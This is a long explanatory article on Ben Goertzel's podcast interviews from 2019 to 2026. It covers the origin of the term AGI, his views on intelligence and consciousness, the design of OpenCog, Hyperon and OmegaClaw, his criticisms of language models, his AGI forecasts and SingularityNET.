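# Ben Goertzel's long interviews on artificial general intelligence, 2019 to 2026

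## The interviews, and what Goertzel means by intelligence and consciousness

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and AI researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build machines that think as broadly as people do. According to Skeptic, he took a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989 and then taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In the late 1990s he founded Webmind, a New York company that tried to make a mind out of many cooperating programs spread across the internet. It ran out of money in 2001, when the dot-com boom ended. His next company, Novamente, wrote much of the code that he and others released in 2008 as OpenCog, an open-source project he still leads. He also co-founded SingularityNET, a network with no central owner on which AI programs can find and pay for one another's services. He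 was formerly chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia, and director of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is now known for its warnings about artificial general intelligence.

That technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can generalise beyond what it was taught roughly as well as people can. Superintelligence, which Goertzel also calls ASI, is AI far more capable than any human. Much of the recent argument about both concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 is an early example, and ChatGPT and Claude run on later ones. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend.

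Goertzel's fullest podcast conversation on these subjects is the four-hour Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020). A year earlier, he laid out his plans in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, which Metacast's *EP3 Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2019) dates to 15 July 2019. He returned to Rutt's show to discuss his general outlook, in a conversation described in Audible's *EP 330 Worldviews* (2026). The hardest questioning about risk came from Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, who takes the pessimist's side throughout *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Other long interviews include Jon Krohn's *The Short Path to Artificial General Intelligence with Dr Ben Goertzel* and the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025).

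Two of the dates in the table are estimates. The date for "AGI in 5 Years?", his later appearance on Machine Learning Street Talk, is based on the episode's notes on VoiceRank, which cite a paper from September 2024. The date for his episode of Inner Cosmos, the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast, is based on the episode's page, which lists a conference that opened on 27 July 2026 as upcoming.

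| Date | Show and host | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2019 | The Jim Rutt Show, episode 3 | General and narrow AI; OpenCog |
| June 2020 | Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 103 | The name AGI, OpenCog, SingularityNET, Sophia, death |
| August 2021 | Machine Learning Street Talk, episode 58 | Artificial general intelligence |
| 18 July 2023 | Super Data Science, episode 697 (Jon Krohn) | What to combine with deep learning to reach AGI |
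| September 2024 or later | Machine Learning Street Talk, "AGI in 5 Years?" | Limits of language models, timing, regulation |
| 23 May 2025 | Future of Life Institute podcast | The current AI boom; whether alignment is feasible |
| 22 January 2026 | The Jim Rutt Show, episode 330 | Consciousness, pattern, parapsychology |
| 2026, before 27 July | Inner Cosmos (David Eagleman) | The step from AGI to superintelligence |
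| 2026 | Doom Debates (Liron Shapira) | Whether superintelligence endangers humanity |

### How AGI got its name

Rutt introduced Goertzel in 2019 as the man who coined "AGI", and Goertzel said he had introduced the term about 15 years before. In the account he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast the next year, most of the credit goes to other people. Around 2001 or 2002 he was collecting papers for a book about machines that could really think, with the working title *Real AI*. The people he approached included Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind; Marcus Hutter, the theorist Legg did his doctorate with; Peter Voss, who ran his own AGI company; and Pei Wang, another former employee of Goertzel's.

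The working title bothered Goertzel because he was also writing programs that analysed genetic data or gauged the mood of chat messages, and those were real AI too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had contrasted "narrow" AI with "strong" AI. Goertzel disliked that pair as well, because the two words are not opposites and cognitive scientists already used "strong AI" for the hypothesis that a digital computer could be conscious. The group discussed alternatives by email (broad, wide, general) until either Legg or Voss, Goertzel cannot remember which, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The term appealed partly because it echoed the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from IQ tests. Wang wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others thought Americans would read GAI as "gay".

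Goertzel dates the book to 2005. Mark Gubrud later pointed out to him that an essay Gubrud had published in about 1997 used the term. Goertzel accepted this cheerfully, telling Fridman that the phrase was obvious in hindsight and that he was waiting for some Russian to produce a use from 1953. In 2026 he told Shapira only that the book had made the term well known, which seems about right.

Goertzel has never much liked the name "artificial general intelligence", and he objects to all three words. "Artificial" suggests an artifice or tool, whereas he wants to build agents. It also sets machines apart from nature, and he thinks they are as much a part of it as people are. If a contrast is needed, he would rather use "engineered" and "evolved". He considers "general" an overstatement, since a fully general intelligence would need infinite computing power, and he says nobody has a good definition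 of "intelligence". He prefers "synthetic intelligence", a term his friend the AI researcher Joscha Bach favours, but concedes that it never caught on.

Goertzel held the first AGI workshop in 2006, in a hotel conference room in Bethesda, Maryland, with about 60 people. He told Fridman that researchers in those days could talk about AGI in the bar after a seminar, as they might talk about time travel, but would have seemed very odd raising it in the seminar itself. The conference series that followed held its nineteenth meeting in July 2026.

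### Two definitions of intelligence

The term AGI is best understood by contrast with earlier AI. Goertzel pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show that in the 1950s nobody knew whether a program could play chess like a grandmaster yet be unable to play checkers without reprogramming. It turned out that one could, which he calls a major discovery. This is why the field needed a separate term for systems that carry what they know from one domain into a very different one.

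People set the standard in this contrast, but Goertzel thinks they are far from the top of the scale. He told Rutt that a person in a maze with 275 dimensions would probably do very badly. He used the same example with Fridman, this time with 750 dimensions, and explained that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, holds a two-dimensional map. In 2026 he argued more broadly to Shapira that, according to physical calculations, a given amount of matter and energy can store and process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does, and that evolution does not produce organisms that reach physical limits. The cheetah, for example, is very fast, but nobody supposes that it is the fastest runner the laws of physics allow.

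What, then, would the top of the scale look like? Hutter and Legg have given the best-known mathematical answer, which defines intelligence as the ability to earn reward across many environments. An environment here is any world that a computer program could generate, and the reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

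V is the expected total reward of the agent π in the environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simpler environments get more weight, but every computable environment gets some, so an agent cannot score well by mastering chess alone.

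Hutter also described an ideal agent, AIXI. In Goertzel's simplified account to Fridman, before each action AIXI reviews its whole history and searches all possible programs for the one that would have made the most rewarding decisions so far. That program then chooses the next action. In Hutter's own equations, AIXI instead chooses each action based on expected future reward. AIXI would need infinite computing power. A variant called AIXItl considers only programs below a set length and running time, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length, so nobody can run it at a useful size either.

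Goertzel calls AIXI beautiful, and he thinks future AIs may design new AIs by starting from AIXItl and automatically specialising it to particular hardware, environments and goals, much as a programmer might tune a general sorting routine for lists of under 10,000 items. But he told Fridman that treating intelligence as the maximising of expected reward, as AIXI's underlying definition does, "is pathological in various ways".

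He did not list the ways, but other parts of the conversation suggest what he had in mind. One is that the definition fits people badly. Goertzel denied that any simple, elegant objective function drives human beings. He said evolution has selected both individuals and groups, which leaves people partly selfish and partly altruistic, along with various more specific tastes. Another is that single-minded maximisers tend to behave badly. He also called corporations pathological because, in his view, they pursue only shareholder value and so turn the work of mostly well-meaning people to harmful ends.

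The alternative he offered comes from his friend David Weinbaum, whose doctoral thesis describes "open-ended intelligence". In this view, an intelligent system is complex and self-organising, and it revises, extends and improves itself together with its environment. It need not have a single function that it always tries to maximise, although it may act for a time as if it did. Goertzel's example was the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which is in some ways more intelligent than the people studying it, who never understand it.

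A defender of Hutter and Legg could fairly reply that their formula measures what an agent achieves and does not require anything inside the agent to represent a reward, so a person with muddled motives can still get a score. The formula also gives sensible answers in odd cases. In the fuller transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), Fridman asked whether viruses are intelligent, and Goertzel brought up Hutter's definition and allowed that, in its terms, a virus does optimise something. But a virus succeeds in so few environments that its total score would be tiny. Open-ended intelligence, at least as Goertzel describes it, provides no score. It may well be the better description of how minds develop, but it would not help anyone decide which of two systems is more intelligent, or whether AGI has arrived.

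For engineering purposes, Goertzel works somewhere between the two. A universal learner is impossible to run, so a designer has to build in assumptions, which statisticians call a prior, about the world the system will face. Goertzel proposes the "embodied communication prior", based on the idea that human minds evolved to control individual bodies that move among solid objects, and to talk with others like them about what they are doing together. This greatly narrows the range of intelligences that physics permits, and Goertzel uses it to work out which kinds of memory and learning a humanlike mind needs.

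### Consciousness

Goertzel deliberately kept consciousness out of that prior. He told Fridman that he had written his paper on it years before, and that it had similar aims to the more recent "consciousness prior" of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio proposed that a learning system should assume that a thought involves only a few variables at a time but can still capture a lot about the world. Goertzel, who likes and admires Bengio, doubted that he was addressing subjective experience at all. Goertzel saw the choice of biases for a general intelligence as a design question, and preferred to argue about it separately from the philosophical question of why subjective experience exists.

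Goertzel does have a theory of consciousness, though. In *Consciousness, panpsychism, and AGI*, a Big Think video that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in July 2023, he says that his perspective is rooted in "a sort of panpsychism", the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world. He puts it on a level with space and time and says that everything has some element of it, including his hat. He has kept the label, and the Audible listing for his January 2026 conversation with Rutt reports that he identifies as a "panpsychic" and regards pattern as more fundamental than stuff.

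That second idea goes back at least to 2009. In the Cosmist Manifesto's *First, Second, Third*, he defined a pattern as a relationship in which one thing represents and simplifies others, and used three categories from the American philosopher Charles Peirce to say where patterns fit. First is raw, unprocessed being. Second is reaction, the feel of one thing's impact on another. Third is relationship, which includes patterns. So even for him, not everything is pattern, and the scheme leaves room for experience that comes before any organisation.

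In the Big Think video, Goertzel calls panpsychism almost obvious and thinks the interesting question is why some things are so much more conscious than others. He attributes the difference to organisation. Unlike a hat, a brain has complex feedback loops, models itself, and responds very differently to slightly different stimuli. He made a similar point at the end of the Fridman interview, saying that human consciousness is largely tied to how the human body and brain are organised. A copy of a person running on a computer might therefore lack some part of it, while having a kind of consciousness of its own.

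Outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether a machine is conscious, as Goertzel had learned from Sophia. He told Fridman that people went on attributing consciousness to the robot even after hearing from the stage how its software worked. He suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers would link two people's brains and increase the bandwidth, and each person should begin to feel the other's mind at the edge of their own. They would then link a brain to a hat, and later to some advanced descendant of Sophia, and compare the results. Goertzel calls this "second-person science" because other people could plug into the same link and see whether they agreed, which makes it less private than introspection but still less detached than reading a dial. The idea is appealing, but volunteers would be feeling everything with their own brains, so a rich enough stream of signals from a machine with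 no inner life might also feel like another mind.

A more serious objection concerns the theory itself. The blog SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* ranks the things people mean by consciousness, from bare interaction with the environment up through reflexes and models of the body to models of one's own models. If the word covers the lowest level, everything is conscious, but the blog calls that victory "pyrrhic" because so little is left of what people wanted explained. Goertzel, for example, cites feedback, self-modelling and sensitivity to explain why a brain is more conscious than a hat. Someone who thinks the hat has no experience could cite all of these too, so the claim that everything is conscious adds nothing to the comparison.

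His best answer would be that it was never supposed to. Panpsychism is meant to explain why there is any experience at all, and feedback loops alone do not obviously explain that. But the hat is still an awkward example, and not every panpsychist would defend it. The philosopher Philip Goff says in his Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Philip Goff*, that consciousness is fundamental and found throughout the physical world, but that this does not literally mean everything is conscious.

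Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that one argument worth having is whether a digital computer can be conscious or whether that needs a quantum computer. Under his panpsychist theory, a laptop has some consciousness, just as a hat does, so the open question for him must be whether a digital machine can have the intense, self-reflective kind that people have. He treats the corresponding question about intelligence as closer to settled. Early in his career he believed that AGI would require quantum computing, but by 2020 he told Fridman that he doubted it.

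## How OpenCog is meant to work, and what he says language models lack

Goertzel's design for OpenCog builds on his embodied communication prior. He asked what kinds of memory a humanlike mind needs, what kind of learning suits each, and how to connect them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he listed several kinds from cognitive psychology. Episodic memory holds a person's life history. Declarative memory holds facts and beliefs, detached from the situations in which the person acquired them. Procedural memory holds skills, such as swinging a tennis racket, and sensory memory holds sights, sounds and the like. He added memory for goals and subgoals, and the ties between memory and emotion.

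In the brain, partly separate networks handle these kinds of memory and learn in different ways, but they evolved together and adapted to each other. An engineer is more likely to build a separate module for each and then connect them, as car makers do. Goertzel thinks AI researchers have gone wrong in this way both when adding neural networks to other systems and when starting with them. Soar, a long-running attempt to model how the parts of a mind fit together, added neural networks as a module for perception, but they didn't change how the rest of the system represented the world. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer began with a neural network and attached a memory matrix, which could hold something like a map of the London Underground. He admired the people behind both systems but considered the combinations very crude.

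### A shared memory

OpenCog keeps every kind of knowledge in the Atomspace, a graph made of nodes joined by links. Unlike in an ordinary graph, a link can join more than two nodes, and it can also point to another link or to a whole region of the graph. For example, if the system rejects a body of information, a single link can point to the entire region that holds it. Each node or link can have a type, as well as numbers that might represent how likely it is to be true or how much it matters for some purpose.

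Separate programs, called agents, do the thinking. Each one reads from the Atomspace, works on what it finds and writes the result back for the others to use. One agent might reason logically while another evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the best. Agents constantly add and remove nodes and links, whereas training a typical neural network changes the strengths of its connections but not their layout.

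This way of working is poorly suited to the hardware that made deep learning successful. Graphics chips are good at multiplying matrices, but OpenCog spends most of its time reading and writing scattered pieces of a graph. In 2020 Goertzel expected suitable graph chips within three to five years. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) mentioned a specialised AGI chip they were still working on.

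### One inference with numbers

The logical part of OpenCog uses term logic, which goes back to Aristotle. Its basic step is to conclude "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C". This suits a graph in which concepts are nodes and implications are links, because each deduction adds a link. Few implications in ordinary life are certain, so the system also has to work out a weight for the new link.

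It does this with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a method that Goertzel and his colleagues developed. PLN gives each statement a strength, which is its estimated probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence lies behind the estimate. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard formula for the strength of a deduction:

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)·(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

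Here s_AB is the probability that an A is also a B, and s_B is the probability that something picked at random is a B. The other symbols follow the same pattern.

Take an invented town where A is dog owners, B is people who go for a walk every day, and C is people who know their neighbours. Suppose that 80% of dog owners walk daily (s_AB = 0.8), 90% of daily walkers know their neighbours (s_BC = 0.9), half the town walks daily (s_B = 0.5) and 60% of the town know their neighbours (s_C = 0.6). Out of 100 dog owners, 80 walk daily, and 90% of those, or 72, should know their neighbours. Among all the townspeople who don't walk daily, the share who know their neighbours is (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9)/0.5, or 30%. Applying that share to the other 20 dog owners adds 6 more. The total is 78, so the system builds the link "dog owners know their neighbours" with a strength of 0.78.

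The formula assumes that A and C are independent within B, meaning that among daily walkers, owning a dog makes no difference to whether someone knows the neighbours. The last step of the calculation needs the same assumption about people who do not walk daily. The assumption would probably be false in a real town, because dogs give neighbours a reason to talk. The result also depends heavily on it. Without it, if dog owners made up only 5% of the town, the same four numbers would be consistent with all of them knowing their neighbours, or with none.

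Goertzel calls the independence assumption crude. He offers an alternative that treats concepts as circles or spheres in a space of features, which gives 0.72 with the numbers above, but he calls that crude too. He points out that other probabilistic methods make similar or worse assumptions, and that PLN can use better ones where there is data to support them. This is a reasonable defence of a single step, but it is less reassuring for a system that would build long chains of steps, since each conclusion becomes a premise for the next.

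### Why the parts have to help each other

Choosing among long chains is also difficult. If every concept has links to 100 others, a logic engine starting from one concept faces 10 billion possible chains of five links, nearly all of them useless. Goertzel plans to have other kinds of learning guide the choice. For example, a link between two concepts may have grown strong, as in a neural network, because thinking of one tends to bring up the other. This gives the logic engine a reason to check whether the two are logically related. Conversely, once the engine has found that A implies B, the neural side can learn to give B some attention whenever A comes up.

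Goertzel wants OpenCog's components to share unfinished work, not just finished results as many AI systems do. When the logic engine gets stuck on a problem, it should be able to share its partial work with a neural network or an evolutionary learner, so that they can help it continue. Goertzel and colleagues call this mutual help cognitive synergy. It requires all the components to represent their intermediate states in the same form. Goertzel told Fridman that finding that form was the part of OpenCog that fascinated him most.

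Goertzel gave the example of a program that moves a robot's arm. The Curry–Howard correspondence matches programs with proofs, so the system can translate the program into logic, reason about how to improve it, and translate it back into a form that runs quickly. It is hard to keep the logical version compact enough to reason about. Webmind had already combined logic, neural networks and evolutionary learning in one large graph, but he said his team had not done enough of the mathematics to make them work together cleanly, and he called the result "quite a horrible mess".

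Goertzel said that the expressions a logical system like OpenCog learns from experience would mostly be opaque to people, and perhaps even harder to follow than a neural network. The advantage he claimed for them is that software can simplify them more easily.

### From OpenCog to OmegaClaw

When he spoke to Fridman in 2020, Goertzel had been working on designs like this since the mid-1990s. His companies had used OpenCog for language processing, robot control and financial analysis. In a project for Cisco, separate neural networks processed video from separate street cameras, and nobody could transfer what one network had learned to another. His team put their outputs into a shared graph and looked for patterns there, which he said worked well. But he acknowledged that these applications were not the goal, and said that, to the disappointment of everyone involved, the work had "not yet been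 cashed out in an AGI system".

He and his colleagues were about to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch for three practical reasons, though he did not think the underlying theory needed to change. The old code ran on dozens of machines, and he wanted it to run on 10,000. It was also slow at type checking (verifying that pieces of knowledge or program fit together) once the types became complicated. Finally, the Cisco project had shown that the Atomspace was awkward to connect to neural networks, which do their calculations in their own graph.

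The rebuilt version is Hyperon. Its main novelty is a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are pieces of the Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues illustrate it with three stored statements: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. A query with a blank, "$x is a robot", finds the third statement and fills the blank with "Sophia". Because programs and knowledge are stored together, a program can also search for other programs, or for parts of itself, and rewrite them. Goertzel had once concluded that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, having seen some spend 30 years on the language and never get to the AGI. He thinks MeTTa is different because his team had already built prototypes and knew what they wanted the language to do.

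In 2026 he told Shapira that three years of work had produced a scalable infrastructure that "now basically works", and that the team had begun moving two decades of prototypes onto it. So Hyperon has a platform, but most of the mind meant to run on it is still to come.

The most visible product so far is OmegaClaw. It follows the pattern of OpenClaw, an agent that runs a language model in a loop to take actions on a computer and over the internet. OmegaClaw adds an Atomspace, where it records what it did, why, and what the user said. The core is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *OmegaClaw Core* from the ASI Alliance, the group of blockchain projects that SingularityNET belongs to. The agent can rewrite its own code during a conversation. Anyone can install it, and *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* explains how to chat with it over Telegram.

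Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw was the first practical system in his AGI career to show far more capability than he thought he had put in. He said the improvement might not show up on benchmarks, and compared it to ChatGPT, which he said was plainly impressive when it came out even though it was not the best on any benchmark. There appear to be no published measurements of how much the Atomspace improves OmegaClaw. A basic experiment would be to give the same language model the same tasks with and without the symbolic memory and compare the results.

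In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written the week after that summer's AGI conference, Goertzel (2026) says his team does not yet have a set of tests for this. He proposes building one with mazes, robot tasks, mathematical proofs and simulated societies. Groups of OmegaClaw agents would then improve themselves by adding one mechanism at a time from the research literature and keeping it if the tests showed a gain. He calls it a hypothesis that each improvement will help produce more. His list of things that would not count as real progress includes "one impressive demonstration", and OmegaClaw has not yet shown more than that.

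The essay also addresses a problem that has always made OpenCog hard to judge. If general intelligence emerges only when all the parts work together, 19 mechanisms out of 20 might achieve very little, and a disappointing result would never count against the design. Goertzel accepts that performance may jump when the parts come together, but he argues that any worthwhile mechanism should clearly help on some measures as soon as it is added, even if it hurts on others. So if the team adds many mechanisms and the scores hardly change, he will find it hard to blame the missing ones.

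### Language models in 2020 and 2026

Large language models have advanced much faster than OpenCog. When Fridman asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 understood language, Goertzel replied that "it understands nothing" and called it "a complete idiot", though a brilliant one. He said a hypothetical GPT-20 would not understand language either, because "size is not gonna buy you understanding", any more than a faster car will get anyone to Mars. But he admitted that deep learning researchers had made "essentially trivial systems" work much better than he had expected.

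His verdict drew on experiments in which his team tried to get software to work out a language's grammar from raw text. They tried to extract the rules from a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, but found the information scattered throughout the network in a form that looked nothing like grammar. So they used the network to test proposed rules instead. A symbolic program would propose a rule and generate some sentences that followed it and others that broke it. If the network rated the sentences that followed the rule as more probable, that was evidence for the rule.

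This worked better, but it is odd evidence for the claim that the network understands nothing, because a network that can tell good sentences from bad ones has learned a lot about grammar. Goertzel also said that, given sentences with known structures, researchers could train a program to read a sentence's structure from the network's internal state. The network lacked a compact, explicit set of rules, but so do most people. Goertzel himself suggested that the brain's visual and motor areas hold tangled representations that other areas consult in much the same way.

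By 2026 his tone had changed a good deal. He told Shapira that language models could, "in their own erratic way", write essays, do mathematics, work out new physics theories and control robots. He placed himself between Gary Marcus, a critic who regards them as a dead end for AGI, and those who expect to reach AGI by scaling them up with a few additions. He said they can be a valuable part of an AGI but, in their current form, not its centre. He described them as a "knowledge oracle" that the main thinking loop can consult, which is close to the role he gave the transformer in 2020.

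OmegaClaw, the system Goertzel is most excited about, does not yet match that description very well. It depends heavily on a language model, the component whose role he wants to reduce. He writes in his essay that the developers are still moving control from the language model into the Atomspace "step by step".

He still names four main faults in language models:

- **Grounding.** They are bad at tying their reasoning to observed reality, which is part of why they make things up.
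- **Memory.** They are poor at remembering past events, at keeping facts for the long term, and even at keeping track of a long conversation.
- **Continual learning.** Companies train a model, freeze it and then put it to use, whereas a brain learns and acts at the same time. If training simply continued, new learning would tend to overwrite old, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.
- **Creativity.** They recombine what they were trained on in shallow ways. He says that nobody is trying to fix this because there is plenty of money to be made without it.

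He grants that companies have partly made up for the first two by attaching memory stores and other software, but he does not think these additions go far enough. He attributes much of the problem to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output and passes it back through every layer to work out how each connection should change. In predictive coding, which he wants to use instead, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and connections change according to the local prediction error. Goertzel's team is building predictive coding software called FabricPC. He hopes to apply it to the later stages of training a language model, so that the model could keep learning while OmegaClaw uses it.

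That is a long way off. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis by a researcher sympathetic to the method, the main challenge is getting it to work in networks of more than ten layers on large image datasets, "let alone large language models". Learning locally also doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, because a connection that changes to suit a new example may still make the network worse at an old one.

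Goertzel also responds to the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Goertzel told Shapira that the weak form, that AGI needs scale, was familiar long ago. He considers the strong form, that scale is enough, to be false. As evidence he cited the accidental release of some 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he said showed how much machinery surrounds the model. But a commercial product needs a lot of code for many reasons, and he also says that a comparable agent takes about 200 lines of MeTTa, though those lines rely on Hyperon.

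His two versions also leave out the part of Sutton's argument that is most awkward for him. OpenCog's designers chose its types of memory and rules of inference by hand. Goertzel could reply that they left the system to learn its own knowledge, and that he avoided academic AI in the 1980s because researchers there were trying to type the knowledge in. Still, the bitter lesson suggests that learned structure will eventually beat designed structure as well.

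### The evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is now the hardest test of his claims. In 2025, four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with evolutionary search, on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A journalist wrote in Quanta Magazine that the scale of the change AI is bringing to mathematics became clearer over the summer of 2026. Some projects now aim at research-level problems, such as finding useful constructions and settling conjectures, according to *AI for Mathematics*.

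Goertzel told Shapira that the key to success in mathematics and programming is a loop that joins the language model to something else, such as a program that verifies proofs. He said the other program is "providing grounding in reality, which the LLM itself doesn't do". *AI for Mathematics* describes the same arrangement, in which a model attempts a formal proof, a proof-checking system such as Lean reports the errors, and the model repairs them. On this view, the mathematical results are a success for the hybrid systems he has recommended all along. AlphaEvolve fits this view especially well because it uses evolutionary learning, which he wants to add to OmegaClaw for creativity.

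This is a good defence on grounding, because a proof checker gives a model a firm standard of truth that it would otherwise lack. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since most areas of life have no equivalent of Lean.

It works much less well for creativity, because a checker can reject bad constructions but can't produce good ones. AlphaEvolve's 23 improvements don't settle whether language models can be creative, since they came from a language model combined with an evolutionary search, and Goertzel could fairly credit the combination. But much of human mathematics also consists of recombining known ideas and keeping what works, so calling language models derivative is not enough to show that they cannot create.

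The defence also proves less about OpenCog than he might like. In the loop he describes, the model sends the checker a proof and gets back a report. The two do not need a common representation of their intermediate steps, and neither takes part in the other's reasoning. Goertzel told Fridman that this kind of loose connection would not be enough, yet it lets a model find and repair the mistakes in its own proofs.

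His points about memory and continual learning are stronger. A frozen model with good notes can prove a theorem, however long the proof, and still be unable to get steadily better at a job over months and remember how, as a new employee does. The mathematical results don't settle whether such a model can learn this way. OmegaClaw's symbolic memory could do most to support his case on this question, if somebody measures it.

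## When he expects AGI, and why he wants no one to own it

OmegaClaw is still a long way from AGI, but Goertzel thinks AGI is close. He told Shapira in 2026 that he expects it in 2029, or at least between about 2027 and 2032.

### The forecasts

Goertzel has been predicting when AGI will arrive for almost two decades. Around 2007 he gave several talks titled, as he remembers it, "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", but nobody had built human-level AGI ten years later.

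Goertzel does not seem to have given a date in his 2020 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said only that the singularity, when machines far smarter than people remake the world, would come before a self-sustaining colony on Mars. He thought DeepMind was about a thousand times more likely than OpenAI to succeed, because it had hired people with broad interests and many different approaches to AGI. That estimate now looks far too lopsided. He later told Shapira that OpenAI's ChatGPT finally made the people who control the money take AGI seriously.

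At the Beneficial AGI Summit in early 2024, Goertzel gave 2029 or 2030 as the likely date for AGI and 2027 as a possibility. Later that year, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*, he said it was three to six years away and that he would choose 2029 if he had to bet. One or two years seemed too soon to him, given what companies were planning to release. He thought it would take ten or fifteen years only if there were some large obstacle, such as a world war or the discovery that intelligence depends on quantum mechanics. He also said that his own OpenCog project could reach AGI in two years, but warned that things often take longer than he thinks. The project did not reach AGI in that time.

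Rutt was less sure. He pointed out that an ordinary 16-year-old learns to drive in a week, whereas companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on cars that still needed remote help. Goertzel replied that driving is an unusually bad setting for learning, because a car can't safely experiment. A general intelligence could learn somewhere more forgiving, as children do in a preschool, and carry its skills over. This helps explain why self-driving cars have been slow to develop, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn as much as a teenager from as little experience. For that he relied on Hyperon, whose mixture of methods, he said, had needed less data in some of his biological work.

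His main reason for choosing 2029 comes from Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended the growth curves of computing power and concluded that by 2029 an ordinary computer would have roughly the capacity of a human brain. He assumed that the software would catch up. Goertzel considers this remarkably accurate. But the curves measure only hardware, so predicting AGI from them depends on the assumption about software. Goertzel rejects the idea that scale is enough. He thinks better computers let researchers try more ideas, which makes 2029 plausible, though the curves alone don't establish the date.

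The ten years in the title ran out in 2017. Goertzel told Shapira that the title had a condition, and that humanity "certainly didn't" really try. Shapira accepted this but asked how Kurzweil had then known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI by 2029. Goertzel answered that the curves already include human reluctance, since investors usually wait until a technology has proved itself and then put in a lot of money.

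This excuse for the old forecast is hard to test, because Goertzel never said how much money or effort would count as really trying. The same claim is much easier to test from now on, because he says humanity has been making the effort since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Ten years after that is late 2032, which is also about when his present range ends. If AGI has not arrived by then, he will no longer be able to blame a lack of effort.

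### From AGI to superintelligence

Kurzweil expected 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, which he put in 2045. Goertzel says he told Kurzweil at the time that this was too slow. In 2024 Goertzel thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would take months to years. In 2026 he was more specific, and expected a system well above human level within six to twelve months and one far above it a year or two after that.

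Goertzel thinks a human-level AGI could first improve itself by working as a programmer and mathematician on its own code. Present-day software, in his view, wastes so much computing power that rewriting it would make the system 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same machines. Next the AGI would adjust existing chip factories to make chips better suited to it, which might bring another hundredfold gain within a year or two. Together, the two steps would bring a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times. After that, it might invent a new kind of hardware.

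These numbers are guesses about efficiency, and Goertzel does not say how much more intelligent a system becomes when it runs 100 times more efficiently. But he also told Shapira that researchers probably need a great many machines just to run the experiments that lead to better learning algorithms. An AGI would also have to run experiments and wait for the results, so his months might become years, though probably not Kurzweil's 16.

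He expects only the AGI's own caution to slow the process. He said that even if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron, he would go carefully for fear of damaging it, and he hopes a well-made AGI would do the same. He does not want an American AGI and a Chinese one each having to rewrite itself faster than the other.

This is why he considers the transition from the first human-level AGI to superintelligence the most dangerous time. The machines would be about as clever as people or a little cleverer, so people could still direct them, and many would try to use them for their own ends. He sees two realistic outcomes. Either groups all over the world use AGIs for their own aims, or Trump, Xi and Putin each control a powerful one. He prefers the first. He thinks a wise and democratic world government would be better than both, but regards that as science fiction for the next few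 years.

### How SingularityNET works

Goertzel has built SingularityNET as the infrastructure for that first future, but the idea behind it is much older than the company. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents. Goertzel liked this but thought Minsky paid too little attention to what emerges when the agents interact. In 2001 Goertzel and Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, held a workshop on a "global brain" made of AIs across the internet. Heylighen wanted each AI to be simple, with all the intelligence in the collective. Goertzel thought it more practical for some members, such as copies of OpenCog, to be fairly intelligent on their own.

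Such a society needs some way for its members to deal with strangers when nobody is in charge. Goertzel found it in the blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in step so that no single owner can alter it. He described the network to Fridman in 2020 roughly as follows:

1. A developer puts an AI program in a container, which is a package holding everything the program needs to run, and places it on any machine connected to the internet. A second, smaller program in the container handles its dealings with the network.
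2. The blockchain records the program's identity and the kinds of request it will accept.
3. Another program that needs something done sends out a request, and a peer-to-peer search finds programs that offer to do it.
4. The two programs then negotiate over whether to do the job and on what terms.
5. Afterwards one can rate the other, and the rating goes on the blockchain for others to consult.

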